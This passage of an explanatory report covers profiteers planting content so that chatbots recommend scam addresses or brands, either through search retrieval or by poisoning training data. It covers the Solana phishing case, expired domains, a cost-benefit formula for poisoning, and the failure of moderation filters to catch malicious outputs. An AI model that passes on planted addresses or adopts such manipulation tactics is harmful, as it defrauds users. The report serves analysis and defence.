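The requests that named no scam address are better evidence. GPT-5 still produced a malicious address for 213 of 1,035 such requests, and most of the other models did worse. The four original models also had 2,029 malicious domains in common, as would be expected if their developers had collected the same public web pages. But the models also answered the same requests, and a request that named a scam product could have led them all to guess the same address.

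Models sometimes guess web addresses. *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (Rashid, 2025) reports that the security company Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 well-known brands. Of the 97 domains the models gave, 64 belonged to the right company, five belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered or inactive. A scammer could register one of the unused domains and wait for visitors, without planting any text.

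Comparing the date each scam domain first appeared with the model's training cutoff would help distinguish memorized addresses from guessed ones, because a model cannot have learned a domain that didn't exist before its cutoff. Some of the addresses in Chen and colleagues' tests probably came from training, but the study doesn't establish how many.

### Whether scammers aimed at training data

Even an address that a model learned from its training data may have got into that data by accident. Scammers built fake shops and wallets to trick people long before chatbots existed, and crawlers copy those pages along with everything else. Chen and colleagues' lists include such sites, but their method could not show what the owners intended.

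The campaign behind the Solana theft comes closest to deliberate poisoning. Netcraft found that the scammers had promoted their interface through tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code projects on GitHub, some posted by accounts with detailed profiles and a history of believable work. At least five programmers had copied the malicious code into their own public projects. Rashid writes that the scammers designed the accounts so that AI training pipelines would index them.

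Rashid offers no message, advertisement or confession to support this. The same tutorials and profiles would have reassured a human programmer who found them through an ordinary search, and would also have helped an AI system that searched the web. Some of the five projects showed signs of AI-assisted programming, but that doesn't prove an AI tool suggested the address. Netcraft sells protection against such attacks, which gives it a reason to emphasise the threat.

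In a similar later case, Futurism reports that ChatGPT recommended fraudulent shops posing as Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer that went into administration in January 2026 and no longer had its own website. An expert said someone might have poisoned the model, but a search that found only fake shops would explain the answer just as well.

Fraudsters also use expired domains, which Carlini and colleagues studied. TechRadar describes one that had belonged to an arts charity and still had links from the BBC, CNN and Bloomberg. Its new owner filled it with gambling promotions, and ChatGPT cited it when asked about online casinos. The buyer wanted the domain's reputation because it helps pages appear in searches today.

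### Why search usually pays better

A profiteer who plants text for search can quickly find out whether it works, but one who poisons a model's training data must spend money long before there is anything to test.

| | Planting text for search | Poisoning a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| First results | Hours to weeks | Months, once a developer releases a new model |
| Testing | Ask the chatbot and adjust the text | Impossible before release |
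| Main obstacle | Competing pages and moderators | Crawlers, filters, other training data and post-training |
| How long it lasts | Until the page or the search system changes | Until the developer corrects or replaces the model |

The speed depends on the competition. Germain's hot-dog page had no competitors and worked in less than a day, while Shotland's test took weeks. Steve Rubel, of the communications firm Burson, told Axios that influencing AI answers is "a long game" even when the target is search.

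A simple calculation shows what would make training worthwhile:

expected profit = *p* × *g* × *m* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *g* is the extra income per month, *m* is the number of months the effect lasts and *c* is the cost. Suppose a seller pays an agency $15,000 a month to influence searches and earns an extra $20,000 a month. A successful campaign makes $60,000 a year after fees, and a seller who sees no improvement can stop after losing one month's fee. Now suppose the seller instead spends $15,000 once on posts meant for training, and success would bring in the same $20,000 a month for a year. The seller breaks even if the chance of success is about 6 percent, but needs a chance above about 31 percent to do better than with the successful search campaign.

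These amounts are invented, except the agency's fee, which is within the reported range. They show that training could be attractive even with a fairly low chance of success, because the seller pays once and the effect continues without new posts. However, nobody has shown that a seller's chance is close to 6 percent with a commercial model. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, post-training removed most or all of the brand preference that planted comments had created. The income would also start late, and by then the product's price, name or competitors might have changed.

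### When training would still appeal

A Reddit comment that a seller writes for today's searches can also later reach a developer that licenses the site's posts, at no extra cost to the seller. OpenAI pays an estimated $70 million a year for its licence, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. If paid posts do change a future model, the change will probably be a by-product of campaigns aimed at search.

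Some agencies already advertise ways to get brands into AI training data. ContentGrip's *How Reddit is powering brand visibility in the LLM era* tells marketers that Reddit is how a brand "can enter the training data", and Barbarian calls Reddit a "training signal". The promise is convenient for an agency because the client can't check it. If a brand's mentions fall after a month, the agency can claim that the benefit will appear in the next model.

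Poisoning training data would matter more to someone whose customers use AI without a web search, such as programmers who let an assistant complete their code or people who run a model on their own computers. It would also help a seller who expects forums and search engines to remove the posts, since the model could keep repeating a claim after its source was gone.

A scammer could profit from a much smaller effect than a seller could. Giving a dangerous address to one programmer in 100,000 might be worthwhile for a thief who took $2,500 from each victim, though no brand would value so little exposure. The address would have to keep working until the model came out, which could take a year or more. According to Gridinsoft's records, someone registered a replacement for the Solana scam's domain on 23 November 2024, two days after the victim's report. A model trained on the old address would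 have kept recommending it after the scammers had begun to move to the new one. Some scam sites last longer, though. Chen and colleagues found 62 that were missing from a major blocklist, and they think many had been active for over a year.

A seller could also upload altered reasoning examples like those of Chaudhari and colleagues, but would need technical skill and a developer willing to use the dataset. No company or scammer is publicly known to have done this for profit.

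### Forum moderators and Reddit

Volunteers do much of the work of keeping paid posts out of chatbots' sources. On r/loseit, a weight-loss forum, moderators keep a list of brands they suspect of hidden advertising and automatically filter out any mention of them. One moderator, Dan, told The Verge that real customers may not name the brand of their new smartwatch, whereas advertisers use exact product names and only praise the products. Another forum, r/FoodNYC, warns businesses against commenting on old posts, which people may have stopped reading but chatbots can still retrieve.

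A list of banned brands also blocks honest customers, and someone could get a competitor banned by posting clumsy advertisements in its name. Adivi has become more suspicious of small brands in general, even though forums like hers once helped them find customers. In r/biohackers, people with sincere questions about hormone therapy could no longer start their own threads.

The music forum r/indieheads chose a less restrictive approach. Its moderators found four accounts that they believed belonged to record labels, and set up a verification scheme that lets labels take part under their own names. Dozens have joined. The scheme suits businesses willing to be open, but not those whose posts work only if readers think a customer wrote them.

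Reddit bans spam but has no sitewide rule on AI-written posts, according to Tech Brew. In July 2026 the company said that new AI tools were catching 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day, according to The Next Web's *Reddit fights AI marketing 'slop' with its own AI*. Without an estimate of how many the tools miss, that number could mean that they work well or that the problem is very large.

### Search companies' spam rules

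Google extended its spam policy to AI-generated answers on 15 May 2026, according to AI CERTs, so manipulating an AI summary now breaks the same rules as manipulating ordinary search results. The usual penalty is a lower ranking or removal from results. A Google spokesperson told The Verge that Reddit "gets no special preference" and that the company had kept its results "99% spam-free for years", but the spokesperson did not explain how the company measures this for AI answers.

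Search companies can hurt this trade more than any single forum can, because changing how they select sources affects every planted post at once. The August fall in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit would have hurt the trade whether or not OpenAI intended it to. But a lower ranking is a weak punishment for a covert seller, who can start again elsewhere while the forum that hosted the post loses visitors.

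Before an AI system displays generated code, it could check any web addresses in it against lists of known scams. This would have caught every address that Chen and colleagues counted, since they used such lists to identify them, but would miss scams too new to be listed. General safety filters did much worse. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of 3,452 malicious outputs, and Meta's Llama Guard flagged 8.4 percent. Letting GPT-4o search the web, with an instruction to check every address, reduced its failure rate on the stress test only from 50 to 29 percent.

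### Fake reviews and hidden advertising

Lawmakers wrote much of consumer law to stop sellers from posing as customers, so it applies more readily to paid deception than computer-crime law does to a protester's joke. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews and testimonials by people who don't exist or never used the product. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation.

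Under the rule, a review must appear on a site at least partly dedicated to collecting reviews, which may exclude a Reddit discussion. A planted comment could still count as a testimonial, which the rule defines as any promotional message that consumers are likely to take for another customer's experience. Under the Commission's separate guidance on endorsements, paid posters who have really used the product should still disclose the payment clearly.

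European Union law always treats it as unfair for a trader to pose as a consumer, and a 2019 amendment also banned submitting or commissioning false reviews. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains a similar ban, which took effect in April 2025. The UK's competition regulator can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. China's Advertising Law requires that consumers be able to recognise an advertisement as one. *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, an analysis by the advertising lawyers' association GALA, describes the March broadcast as a sign that regulators will pay closer attention to sellers who target AI systems.

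Arguing that a post written for a chatbot doesn't deceive consumers would probably be a weak defence for a seller. People also read public posts, and the seller may be targeting the chatbot to influence its users. These laws would be harder to apply to a page that no human visits and whose claims are vague or partly true. Regulators would also have to connect an anonymous account to the business that paid for it, which is difficult when an agency hires freelancers in other countries.

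A disclosure may not reach a chatbot's users even when the poster obeys the law. A poster might begin a comment by saying that they work for the manufacturer, but a chatbot can repeat the recommendation and leave that out, just as the rewritten rabies story left out the details that marked it as a joke. The chatbot's user would then see what looked like independent advice. It is unclear who would be responsible for the omission, although 404 Media notes that a German court has ruled that Google can be liable for what its AI Overviews show.
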